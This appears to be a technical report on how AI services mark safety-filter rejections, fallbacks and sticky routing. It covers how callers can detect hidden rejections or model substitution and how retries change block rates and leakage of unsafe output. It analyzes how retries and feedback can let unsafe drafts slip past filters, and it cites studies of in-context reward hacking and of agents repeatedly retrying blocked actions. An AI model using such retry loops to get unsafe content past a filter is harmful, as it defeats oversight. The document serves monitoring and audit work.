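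Anthropic's documentation from 16 June still showed the block without a category, but the company's Ruby library had the `trigger` field by 18 June. The November documentation describes the field in full, so callers can now see the category unless it is null. Tools built on the interface may take longer to reflect the change. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, still described the category as unavailable on 24 November.

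A second gap has widened since June. After a conversation has fallen back once, Anthropic's service records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves the cost and delay of another attempt that the filter would probably reject. The service stores the decision for about an hour as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the earlier conversation together with the model's name.

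These later answers have no fallback block, because no model declined anything on those turns. The sales manager might ask about a threat on one turn and about payment terms on the next. The weaker model would answer both, but only the first answer would have the block. In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming requests, but it now also covers streaming ones.

The caller can still detect a sticky turn from the list of attempts, which has an entry for the substitute model and none for the model the caller requested. Suppose the filter rejects the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, and sticky routing sends the remaining seven to the substitute. The ten responses contain one fallback block, for the single rejection, and eight `fallback_message` entries, one for each answer from the substitute. Counting entries would therefore overstate the rejections, while counting blocks would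 miss seven of the answers the weaker model gave.

Anthropic's advice on monitoring can fail here. Anthropic suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a substitute, and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge. This is meant to catch rejected requests that no substitute answered. But the ten-turn conversation adds one refusal and eight substitute answers. If seven other requests were refused and no substitute answered them, both counts would be eight and the alarm would not go off. Leaving out the sticky turns before comparing the counts would fix this.

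Sub-agents create the third gap. The `fallbacks` parameter applies only to the request that contains it, not to model calls that a tool makes while handling that request. If the Monday agent used a tool that called a second model to summarize the tickets, and the filter rejected that call, the tool would get a refusal with empty content even though the main agent had a substitute ready. The tool might then report a failure, or it might return the empty summary as if there had been no tickets.

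Bricken and colleagues add that no setting turns fallback on for a whole account or session. They single out retry buttons, message regeneration and follow-up calls after a tool has run, because developers often write separate code for these and forget to include the fallback parameter. Even when every request includes it, only the agent whose request the filter rejected switches to the substitute model, while the other agents in the session stay on the original. A report that several agents assembled could then combine the work of two models, but the main agent's last response would include only one model's name.

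### Was the streaming retry ever invisible?

A streamed answer reaches the caller piece by piece as the model writes it. If the classifier rejects the request before any text has gone out, the service can start the stream with the substitute's answer. According to the guide of 9 June, this retry would be "invisible" and no fallback event would appear.

A week later, Anthropic's documentation described the same case differently, with the opening event naming the substitute model and a fallback block preceding the text. The November version gives the same description. Either the service changed during that week or the guide was wrong from the beginning. The guide's word was too strong even by its own account, since the guide told developers that the list of attempts at the end of the stream would always reveal the substitute. The word was accurate for someone who saw only the text as it appeared.

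A rejection in the middle of a stream can still lead a program to record the wrong model. The caller keeps the text it has already received, a fallback block marks the boundary, and the substitute model continues from there. But the stream's opening event contains the original model's name. A program that takes the name from that event would attribute the whole Monday report to Fable 5, though Opus 4.8 might have written most of it.

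### Rejected actions

Claude Managed Agents, a product that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, reports the filter's approvals as well as its rejections. Since 10 September 2026, developers have been able to let the server evaluate each tool call and then run it, deny it or pause for approval. The event for each call includes a field with the result of that evaluation. An overseer can therefore tell an approved action from an unchecked one, which isn't possible with an ordinary text response.

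The same product also contains an unmarked rejection. A developer can restrict an agent to a list of permitted websites. Under a change of 7 October, an agent that tries to open a page on any other site gets an error with the code `url_not_allowed`. If the agent runs a search, however, the search tool omits results from the other sites, and the agent can't distinguish a search that found few results from one that had many removed. A list of permitted sites is cruder than a safety classifier, but it could affect the agent's report in much the same way.

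### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own content filter. According to Microsoft's description of the filter (version of 17 November 2025), a rejected prompt makes the call fail with error code 400, while a rejected answer comes back with success code 200. For a rejected answer, the `finish_reason` field, Azure's counterpart to `stop_reason`, has the value `content_filter`.

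The pipeline copied the Monday threat from a support ticket into the prompt, so the prompt filter might catch it and return an error. If the prompt got through and the model quoted the threat in its draft, the output filter could reject the draft but return a success code. An operator who watched only error rates would miss this second kind of rejection and might conclude that the output filter rarely rejects answers.

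Azure's filter rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on four severity levels. According to LiteLLM's documentation, the error for a rejected prompt can include these ratings. Microsoft's simplest example of this error contains only the code `content_filter` and the message "The response was filtered". The message is misleading because the filter rejected the prompt and there was no response.

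Microsoft lets approved customers switch the filter to a mode that blocks nothing but still returns the ratings, much like the "noop" action in Guardrails AI. An evaluator could use this mode to see what the filter would have rejected, since it returns the unfiltered answer along with the ratings.

A caller can also request several answers to one prompt, for example to choose the best. Azure marks each answer separately, so a caller that requested three reports might get two with the value `stop`, for a normal finish, and one with `content_filter`. The status code for the whole response is 200. The response includes the rejection, but a program that picks the first complete report and discards the others masks it, even without a retry.

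When Azure streams an answer, it sends each segment as it becomes available and stops when it detects content that the filter should reject. The `content_filter` value arrives with the last segment, after the reader has seen the earlier ones. Microsoft lets each application decide what to do next. It describes no automatic switch to another model, and so no marker to show that one happened.

### When the filter itself doesn't run

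If a filter crashes or responds too slowly, the service must either withhold the answer or deliver it unchecked. According to Microsoft, Azure completes the request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time.

When the content filter does not run, the response still has the success code, ordinary text and an ordinary `finish_reason`. The only sign that the filter did not run is an error in the `content_filter_result` field, with the code `content_filter_error` and a message that the contents are not filtered. In Microsoft's examples, an answer that passes every check has no filter details. A program that ignores those details would therefore treat unfiltered answers the same as answers that passed the filter.

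An operator who counts only rejections is unlikely to notice such an outage. Suppose the filter normally rejects 2% of answers and stops working for one hour out of 24, with steady traffic. The day's rejection rate falls to about 1.92%, well within ordinary variation. Even if a longer outage caused a noticeable drop, the operator could mistake it for an improvement in users' behavior. An operator who knows about the `content_filter_error` codes can easily count them to tell whether the filter failed.

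Microsoft notes that its content filter doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a company transcribed its customer calls with Whisper and saw no rejections, it couldn't infer from this whether callers had made threats.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* doesn't describe what the caller receives if a classifier fails to run, so a developer can't tell whether to expect an error, a delay or an unchecked answer. For a safety team, a classifier failure may be the most important case.

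Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can attach their own filter, a feature that left its test phase on 20 October 2026. Claude holds each prompt until the customer's security server allows or denies it, and the customer can configure what happens if the check fails. A compliance log records every denial, but the release notes mention no entry for a prompt that went ahead because the server didn't answer.

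### Amazon, OpenAI and Google

Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude alongside other models. Amazon's example of a rejection by Fable 5 on Bedrock has the same refusal code, category and explanation fields as Anthropic's own interface. The explanation is worded differently from the one in Anthropic's November example for the same category, which illustrates why software shouldn't depend on the wording.

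According to Anthropic's June documentation, server-side fallback was not available on Bedrock. The November version lists it as available only on Anthropic's own interface and on one version of its service at Google Cloud. A Bedrock customer can instead use an add-on to Anthropic's client library that repeats the request on another model and inserts the same kind of fallback block. Because the customer's own software adds this block, it doesn't appear in the raw responses from Bedrock.

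A developer who writes the retry by hand gets two separate responses, a refusal and an ordinary answer. The answer has no marker showing that it followed a refusal, and only the developer's code connects the two. Amazon lets the customer attach a token from the refusal to the second request, but the token is meant to reduce the cost of switching models.

Most of the evidence on what OpenAI's and Google's own interfaces return after a rejection comes from researchers who encountered rejections during tests. What they received may depend on the model and the route. In the earlier examples, OpenAI's rejections appeared as failed calls or empty answers, and its diversion of requests to GPT-5.2 left a record in the request logs.

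In the *DEPUTYBENCH* tests, Google's Gemini returned a fixed sentence after a rejection. This is the only one of these signals that a person can understand without software, but it is also the hardest for a program to recognize. A program could search for the sentence, but the search would fail if Google changed the wording, and it could match a report that quoted the sentence even if nothing had been rejected.

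In the following comparison, a dash marks a point that the evidence leaves open.

| Service and date of evidence | Rejection signalled | Reason given | Recovery marked | Filter outage marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's interface (Anthropic, 24 November 2026) | Success code with "refusal" | Category, sometimes null | Yes, but sticky turns only in the model name and list of attempts | No signal described |
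| Claude on Amazon Bedrock (AWS, undated, June 2026 or later) | "refusal", as above | Category and explanation | Only if the customer's software adds a marker | – |
| OpenAI models on Azure (Microsoft, 17 November 2025) | Error 400 for prompts, success code with "content_filter" for answers | Breakdown by category possible for prompts | No automatic recovery described | Yes, "content_filter_error" |
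| OpenAI's interface (tests and documentation, 2026) | Error message or empty answer | – | Model name in request logs, for the GPT-5.2 diversion | – |
| Google Gemini (*DEPUTYBENCH*, 2026) | Fixed sentence in place of an answer | General mention of filters | – | – |

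## Can a caller detect a hidden rejection from the outside?

If a response doesn't mark a rejection, the caller can look for signs of one only in the answer's text and a few other details, such as its response time and price. The text is less useful for detecting a rejection than one might expect.

### What the text can't show

Suppose the model writes one of three reports from the Monday tickets. The filter rejects any draft that quotes the threat, and the pipeline repeats the same prompt until a draft passes.

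| Report | How often the model writes it | How often the caller receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the threat | 20% | 0% |
| Mentions only a complaint about deliveries | 50% | 62.5% |
| Leaves the incident out | 30% | 37.5% |

The complaint version can reach the caller on the first attempt (probability 0.5), after one rejection (0.2 × 0.5), after two (0.2² × 0.5), and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.2), or 0.625. In general, if the model writes draft *y* with probability *P(y)* and the filter rejects a share *r* of all drafts, the caller receives each acceptable draft with probability *P(y)*/(1 − *r*), which is the probability of that draft given acceptance.

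Suppose another company's pipeline has no filter. Its model never quotes threats, perhaps because of its training, and writes the complaint version 62.5% of the time and the version without the incident 37.5% of the time. It and the filtered pipeline deliver the same reports at the same rates, so a test based only on the text must flag both equally often, however many reports it uses. If it flagged the filtered pipeline 90% of the time, it would also wrongly flag the unfiltered one 90% of the time.

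A caller also can't tell from the text of a single report whether a rejection came before it. In the filtered pipeline, 20% of delivered reports follow at least one rejection. That share is the same for both versions of the report, because the model starts again with the same chances after each rejection. A caller who knew all the percentages in the table would still put the probability of an earlier rejection at 20% after reading the report.

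A hidden rejection may be somewhat easier to detect when the model regenerates with feedback, because the second draft may differ from a typical first one. If the model left the incident out mainly after such feedback, a report without it would be more likely to have followed a rejection. But the caller would need to know how the model writes with and without feedback, and a single unfiltered model could still produce the same overall mix of reports.

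A caller who can run the same model without the filter has a better chance of detecting hidden rejections. In the example, the unfiltered model would write 14 reports without quoting the threat only about 4% of the time, so 14 such reports from the pipeline would be fair evidence that something is removing the quotations. If the filter rejected one draft in 36, the caller would need 107 reports for similar confidence. The caller still couldn't be sure of the cause, because a hidden instruction not to quote threats would have the same effect.

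### Response time

A retry takes time even if the final text shows no sign of it. If attempts run one after another and each is rejected independently with probability *r*, the mean number of attempts per request is 1/(1 − *r*). For a filter that rejects one draft in 36 (*r* = 0.0278), the mean is about 1.03.

If each attempt took 10 seconds on average, the filter would add 0.29 seconds to the average response. If the standard deviation for single attempts were 5 seconds, a caller who knew the exact average time for one attempt would need about 2,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A company that runs 1,000 reports a night could collect that many in two nights. Knowing that average is harder, because a busier server or slightly longer tickets could easily add 0.3 seconds.

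The delay is much larger for the few requests that involve a retry, but longer delays also have more possible causes. Out of 3,600 requests, about 100 would have a rejected first draft. If half of those took more than 20 seconds, and so did 4% of the other 3,500, the caller would see 190 slow responses, only 50 of which followed a rejection. A slow response would therefore raise the probability of a rejection from about 3% to 26%, which might justify checking for one but not alleging that it happened.

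A pipeline can also remove the timing signal by drafting in parallel. If it starts three drafts at once, waits for all of them and delivers one that passed, it takes just as long when the filter rejects two drafts as when it rejects none. It would need a second round only if the filter rejected all three, which would happen about once in 47,000 requests if the filter rejects one draft in 36. Since the pipeline generates three drafts every time, its token count wouldn't reveal the rejections either.

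### Tokens, prices and model names

Token counts are exact, so a single mismatch can be informative. If a caller received a 420-token report but was charged for 600 output tokens, the other 180 might belong to a rejected draft. They might also be hidden reasoning, which some services charge for but don't display. A list of attempts such as Anthropic's `usage.iterations` would show which explanation was correct.

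The company running the pipeline can look for hidden rejections by comparing its provider's invoice with the reports it delivered. If rejected drafts were as long as accepted ones, a filter that rejected one in 36 drafts would add about 2.9% to the output tokens. Rejections the provider doesn't charge for would be missing from the invoice, and a customer who paid a fixed price per report would see no difference.

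Some services also return a summary of the model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses these summaries to check which model produced an answer. After a regeneration, the instruction to avoid violent content might appear in the summary, though a pipeline could easily discard the summary.

The reported model name can reveal a fallback but not a retry on the same model. It can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) was automatically rerouting requests for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex because the upstream provider was returning errors. *Feat: add model reroute notification*, a code change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, made it notify client programs whenever the model switches. The developers kept the notification generic so it could later cover capacity planning, so a program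 shouldn't treat every notification as a safety rejection.

### The Codex rerouting of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, a developer who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had suddenly become much slower, with a "very different feeling". The developer turned on Codex's detailed logging and posted a log entry on the forum Hacker News, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The entry named the responding model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. Its other fields looked like those of a successful response, with the status "completed" and no error.

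GPT-5.3-Codex was a week old at the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says it was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. That decision activated the safeguards that diverted suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had advertised the new model as 25% faster, so a slowdown would be consistent with a switch to an older one.

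Most clients didn't yet display a notice of such diversions. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic. It was applying some checks to whole accounts, so a developer with a flagged account could get GPT-5.2 even for a harmless request. The developer could tell from the model name in the log that the request had been diverted, but couldn't conclude that anything was wrong with it. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

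OpenAI acknowledged that its checks might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, but this doesn't establish why this developer was affected. Developers could regain access by verifying their identity. However, a later commenter in the Hacker News thread reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification. The commenter said they could now spot it quickly because the difference was "apparent".

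Later notices weren't always clear. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, quotes a banner warning that the user's conversations had several cybersecurity flags and that "Responses may take longer". A user who read only this would expect a delay, not a different model. The post also describes a user whom the system flagged in April during routine work on a program's interface. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier.

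OpenAI API customers could expect a clearer signal. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a policy under which requests from a customer who had lost access over suspicious traffic would fail with the error code `cyber_policy`.

The developer detected the fallback, but under unusually good conditions. They had used the model for hours, the change was noticeable, and the log still contained the true model name. Users who received GPT-5.2 and noticed nothing had no reason to post, so the case doesn't show how often people detect such a switch. The recipient of one Monday report would have much less evidence.

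### Audits of model substitution

Several research groups have studied a related problem, in which a provider advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. They mainly measure a test's power, the probability that it detects a substitution when one has occurred.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. For most pairs of different models, it detected a complete swap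 every time, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where providers offered four Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven returned text that differed from the output of Meta's published models, some by more than a different model's output would have.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a model with answers from a compressed version of it and applied the same kind of test. With 20% of the answers substituted, the test did no better than chance, though this was a hard case because the compressed version was very similar to the original. The researchers also point out that a provider could recognize well-known test prompts and use the advertised model only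 for those.

Later methods look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at random output have characteristic biases. Suppose a substitute model handles a share *ε* of requests, and a share *q* of its answers would be very unusual for the advertised model. The probability of seeing no such answer in *m* requests is (1 − *εq*)^*m*. With *ε* = 5% and *q* = 90%, this falls to about 5% after 65 requests.

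In this favorable case, halving the substitution rate doubles the number of requests needed. Across commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 64 requests at a rate of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. If the two models' answers overlap too much, the auditor has to detect a small shift in the average instead, and halving the rate quadruples the number needed.

Those figures come from a diagnostic comparison. A more cautious version of the audit, with a fixed threshold and 80 requests, detected 30% substitution with a mean power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The mean excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which the researchers had classed as hard to distinguish. Many of those pairs were closely related models.

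*KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge. Two rounds of its audit reached 95% power only when a cheap substitute handled 15–34% of requests, or when a substitute of the same class as the advertised model handled 22–55%.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompts, including real conversations, programming and mathematics. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Providers legitimately use different settings, which can make a whole batch of answers slightly more surprising, so the method first adjusts for the batch and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. The following figures show the method's power for short answers when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

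| Substitute | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 5% substituted, 400 requests | 10% substituted, 200 requests | 25% substituted, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 76% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 29% | 57% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous release (Qwen3.6-27B, one provider) | 9% | 17% | 33% | 73% |

The method kept false alarms below 7% on 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest. It usually did better with longer answers, but its power to detect another deployment of the previous release never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

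### From substituted models to hidden rejections

These audits are poorly suited to detecting retries on the same model. If the Monday pipeline retries with an unchanged prompt, the advertised model could have written every delivered report on its first attempt, so API-TAIL would have nothing unusual to count. A test like Gao and colleagues' could in principle detect the missing drafts by comparing the pipeline with an unfiltered copy, but removing one draft in 36 would change the distribution of reports very little.

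The methods apply more directly to a fallback because it brings in a different model. But safety fallbacks often use a related model, as when GPT-5.3-Codex falls back to GPT-5.2, and related models are the hardest to tell apart. API-TAIL also requires a local copy of the advertised model, so it can't test models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5, whose developers don't release the weights.

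The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. A provider trying to save money can substitute a cheaper model on any request, so an auditor can test for this with harmless prompts, such as requests for random numbers. But those prompts should not trigger a safety filter. An auditor could send thousands of them, find the advertised model every time, and still not know whether a report that quotes a threat would go to a different model. Harmless prompts would detect the fallback only if it extended beyond the rejected request, as with OpenAI's account-level checks or Anthropic's sticky routing.

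*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test of Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers of model access. Its prompts included two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which brings it closer to what an auditor of hidden rejections would need. A difference on those prompts could come from a safety filter as well as from a substituted model, so an auditor would have to compare the results with those on harmless prompts. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify that a provider serves the advertised model.

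A difference in outputs doesn't prove a fallback either. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers offering the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart because of differences in compression and software. Mei and colleagues tested a provider that openly added its own instructions to prompts. Their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which software they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3%. With proof of which model answered, a caller could detect a fallback to another model. The caller could detect a retry only if the proof also covered the pipeline's own code and that code reported every attempt.

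A caller who controls the input can run a simpler experiment. The company could submit the same set of tickets twice, once with the threat and once with a harmless sentence of similar length, and compare the response times and token counts. With the timings assumed earlier, and a filter that always rejected the first draft containing the threat, ten pairs would usually reveal the extra 10 seconds. The model might just take longer to write about a threat, so the company should compare reports of similar length. It should also keep the experiment small, because repeated violent inputs could get its account flagged.

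## How do retries change the block rate and the amount of unsafe output?

When a pipeline retries after a rejection, fewer requests end in a rejection that the caller can see, and more end in an answer, which may be safe or unsafe. Basic probability gives the size of each change.

### A model with independent attempts

The pipeline has four parameters: the probability *u* that a draft is unsafe, the filter's sensitivity *s*, its false-positive rate *f*, and the maximum number of attempts *K*, including the first. We assume for now that attempts are independent, so a rejection doesn't change the odds for the next draft.

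The filter rejects a draft either because the draft is unsafe and the filter catches it, with probability *us*, or because the draft is safe and the filter makes a mistake, with probability (1 − *u*)*f*. The sum is the attempt block rate, the share of attempts that the filter rejects:

*r* = *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*

The caller sees a rejection only if the filter rejects all *K* drafts. The visible block rate, the share of requests that end this way, is therefore *r*^*K*.

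Leakage is the share of requests for which the pipeline delivers unsafe content because the filter missed it. Any single attempt leaks with probability *u*(1 − *s*). The pipeline makes a second attempt with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on, so the total is *u*(1 − *s*)(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*K*−1)). This series adds up to:

leakage = *u*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*^*K*)/(1 − *r*)

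In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for the probability that an imperfect checker picks a correct answer from several candidates. Here, its two parts are the share of requests that get any answer, 1 − *r*^*K*, and the unsafe share of those answers, *u*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*). The second part doesn't contain *K*, so if attempts are independent, allowing more of them produces more answers but doesn't change the share that are unsafe.

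### Ordinary traffic

Suppose 2% of the drafts in the Monday pipeline are unsafe, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of safe drafts. The attempt block rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.78%. With up to five attempts, the visible block rate is 0.0278^5, about 1.7 in 100 million, so a company that ran 1,000 reports a night would see one fail about once every 165 years.

Leakage rises only slightly, from 0.20% with one attempt to 0.21% with five. This is the best case for retries, because they recover almost all of the safe reports that the filter would have blocked by mistake, nearly 1% of the total, and add very little unsafe output.

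A limit of five retries is realistic. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds an agent's model, describes a design that retries up to five times after a content filter stops a reply and shows each retry as a row on the user's screen.

### Requests that usually yield unsafe drafts

The result is very different when a request usually produces an unsafe draft, perhaps because the user wants something harmful. With *u* = 0.9 and the same filter, the attempt block rate is 81.1%.

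| Maximum attempts | Visible block rate | Safe answer delivered | Unsafe answer delivered (leakage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 65.8% | 17.9% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 45.9% | 41.8% |

In every row, 47.6% of the delivered answers are unsafe. Leakage more than triples from one attempt to five because requests that would have been blocked now receive answers, and nearly half of those answers are unsafe. With unlimited attempts, leakage would approach 47.6%.

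The filter's sensitivity is 90% on every attempt. Testing it on single drafts would measure that correctly, but someone relying on the result could still underestimate by a factor of three how often these requests succeed with retries.

### Busy, idle and broken filters

The table shows reasons a caller might see almost no rejections, other than the filter having little to do. Each case allows up to five attempts. Except in the last row, the filter has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before.

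| Situation | Unsafe drafts | Attempt block rate | Visible blocks per 100 million requests | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle filter, nothing unsafe to catch | 0% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 2.78% | 1.7 | 0.21% |
| Twice as many unsafe drafts | 4% | 4.56% | 20 | 0.42% |
| Busy filter | 10% | 9.9% | 951 | 1.11% |
| Broken filter that passes everything | 2% | 0% | 0 | 2.0% |

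The visible block rate is below one in 100,000 in every row, although leakage ranges from zero to 2%. The broken filter looks best by this measure because it never blocks anything.

Doubling the share of unsafe drafts from 2% to 4% doubles leakage. The company's expected wait for a failed report falls from 165 years to 14, a change nobody would notice. Rejected first drafts rise from 28 to about 46 a night, which someone with the attempt records could spot within a few days.

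Retries also hide a filter that is much too strict. If the false-positive rate rose to 30% on ordinary traffic, the filter would reject 31% of drafts, but only 0.3% of requests would fail all five attempts. The attempt block rate has to reach about 40% before 1% of requests fail. The caller would quickly notice a filter that rejected everything, since no request would get an answer.

### Attempts on one request resemble each other

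The very low visible block rates above assume that attempts fail independently, which real attempts don't. In an experiment by Verma and colleagues that directly tests this assumption, 10.0% of drafts failed the evaluation, so three independent retries should have cleared 99.9% of the failures. The plain retries described earlier cleared only 49.1%. Part of the gap comes from quality standards that almost every draft failed, such as transparency, but retries still cleared only 79.8% of failures on the five dimensions that the researchers considered fixable. Retries did worst on code, where about 30% of drafts failed. Independent retries would have cleared roughly 97% of those failures, but the actual retries cleared 33.1%.

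Iyengar's mathematics data show the same gap. A small Llama model solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the estimate based on each problem's measured rate was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tried.

Safety decisions also tend to repeat when the same request is retried. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and settings. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same decision all 20 times. Decisions on requests about copyrighted material were much less consistent. The models themselves made these decisions, so the results are relevant to *u* but don't measure a filter's errors.

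The formulas may still hold for one prompt at a time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, treated repeats of a single prompt as independent trials, but found that the probability of failure varied substantially between prompts. With that variation, putting the average *r* into the formula for the visible block rate gives the wrong answer. If *r* were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, its average would be 50%, and the formula would give 0.5^5, or 3.1%. The true share of requests that fail five times would be the average of *r*^5, which is 1/6, or 16.7%.

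*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. For one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *K*. Averaged over many prompts, that chance can shrink far more slowly, as a power of *K*, if enough prompts have a very small chance of success on each attempt.

### What correlation does to leakage

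The effect on leakage depends on what carries over between attempts. Suppose 2% of requests always produce unsafe drafts and the other 98% never do. The average *u* is still 2%. With up to five attempts and the same filter, the possibilities are:

| What carries over between attempts on one request | Visible block rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0000017% | 0.21% |
| Whether the draft is unsafe | 1.18% | 0.82% |
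| Whether the draft is unsafe, and the filter's decision | 2.78% | 0.20% |

In the middle row, each unsafe request gets five chances to pass a filter that misses one unsafe draft in ten. The probability that at least one draft gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Since 2% of requests are unsafe, 0.82% of all requests produce unsafe output. Retries therefore quadruple the leakage on traffic that looks ordinary on average. They also hide fewer failures than the simple model suggests, since the caller now sees more than one request in a hundred fail. In the last row, where the filter makes the same decision every time, retries only add cost.

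Most real filters probably fall between those two rows. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, which suggests that a judge's mistakes often repeat. Filters with fixed rules are at the far end. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions against rules in a formal language, so an identical action in an identical situation always gets the same verdict. Agents still retried blocked actions. When denials came without an explanation, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions.

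When the risk comes from the request itself, answers that pass only after several attempts are much more likely to be unsafe. In the middle row of the table, about 0.2% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are unsafe. The share rises to 16% on the second attempt and 94% on the third, because nearly all the harmless requests have already passed. A caller who knew that a report had taken three attempts would have good reason to distrust it, but masking hides the number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a milder form of this effect in programming tasks checked by tests. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts, and wrong solutions were more likely to pass among the hard tasks that remained.

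Rejections are also concentrated in a few requests. In the same example, 2% of the requests cause 88% of the rejections. *Permission Denied* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents under restrictive security settings, where five of 88 tasks accounted for half of the blocked operations. Runs that were blocked from reaching the internet averaged 10.5 denials each. Those denials came from access restrictions, not safety judgments, but the same counting problem applies to safety filters. A jump in the attempt block rate may come from a few requests that are retried many times, so an overseer should count affected requests as well as attempts.

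Falling back to a different model may help less than expected. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of a Llama model and a Gemma model on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the second model often failed on the same problems as the first.

### What feedback does to the next draft

So far, retries have used no information about the rejection. If the pipeline adds the reason for a rejection to the prompt, both *u* and *s* can change. The generator might repair the draft, which lowers *u*. It might also write an equally unsafe draft that the filter is less likely to catch, which lowers *s*.

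If the values differ between the two attempts, leakage after one regeneration is *u*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *r*₁*u*₂(1 − *s*₂). The following invented figures start from the request with *u* = 0.9.

| Second attempt | Unsafe drafts | Sensitivity | Visible block rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 90% | 90% | 65.8% | 16.3% |
| Feedback repairs the draft | 20% | 90% | 15.2% | 10.6% |
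| Feedback only helps the draft pass | 90% | 30% | 22.0% | 60.1% |

Both kinds of feedback sharply reduce the visible block rate, so an operator could report either as a success, but leakage differs between them by a factor of almost six. An operator can't distinguish the two cases by counting rejections and needs an independent judgment of the delivered answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes procedures that only select among outputs from those that adapt their approach to an unchanging grader. Selection can exploit the grader's blind spots when the generator happens to hit them, while adaptation can move toward them. A plain retry is selection, and regeneration with feedback is closer to adaptation.

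Early evidence comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 edited college application essays five times, using feedback and scores from a second copy of the same model. The judge's scores rose, while human scores leveled off and then fell in the last round. The researchers called this in-context reward hacking, meaning that a score improves within a conversation, without any training, while the quality it should measure does not. Scores from a third copy, which judged each essay without seeing the conversation, stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the editing model and the judge saw different amounts of the history, which is a reason to keep a filter from reading earlier attempts. GPT-4 showed less of the effect.

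*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed ten programs through ten rounds of revision under each of four kinds of instruction. Vulnerabilities often persisted or multiplied, even when the instruction was to improve security.

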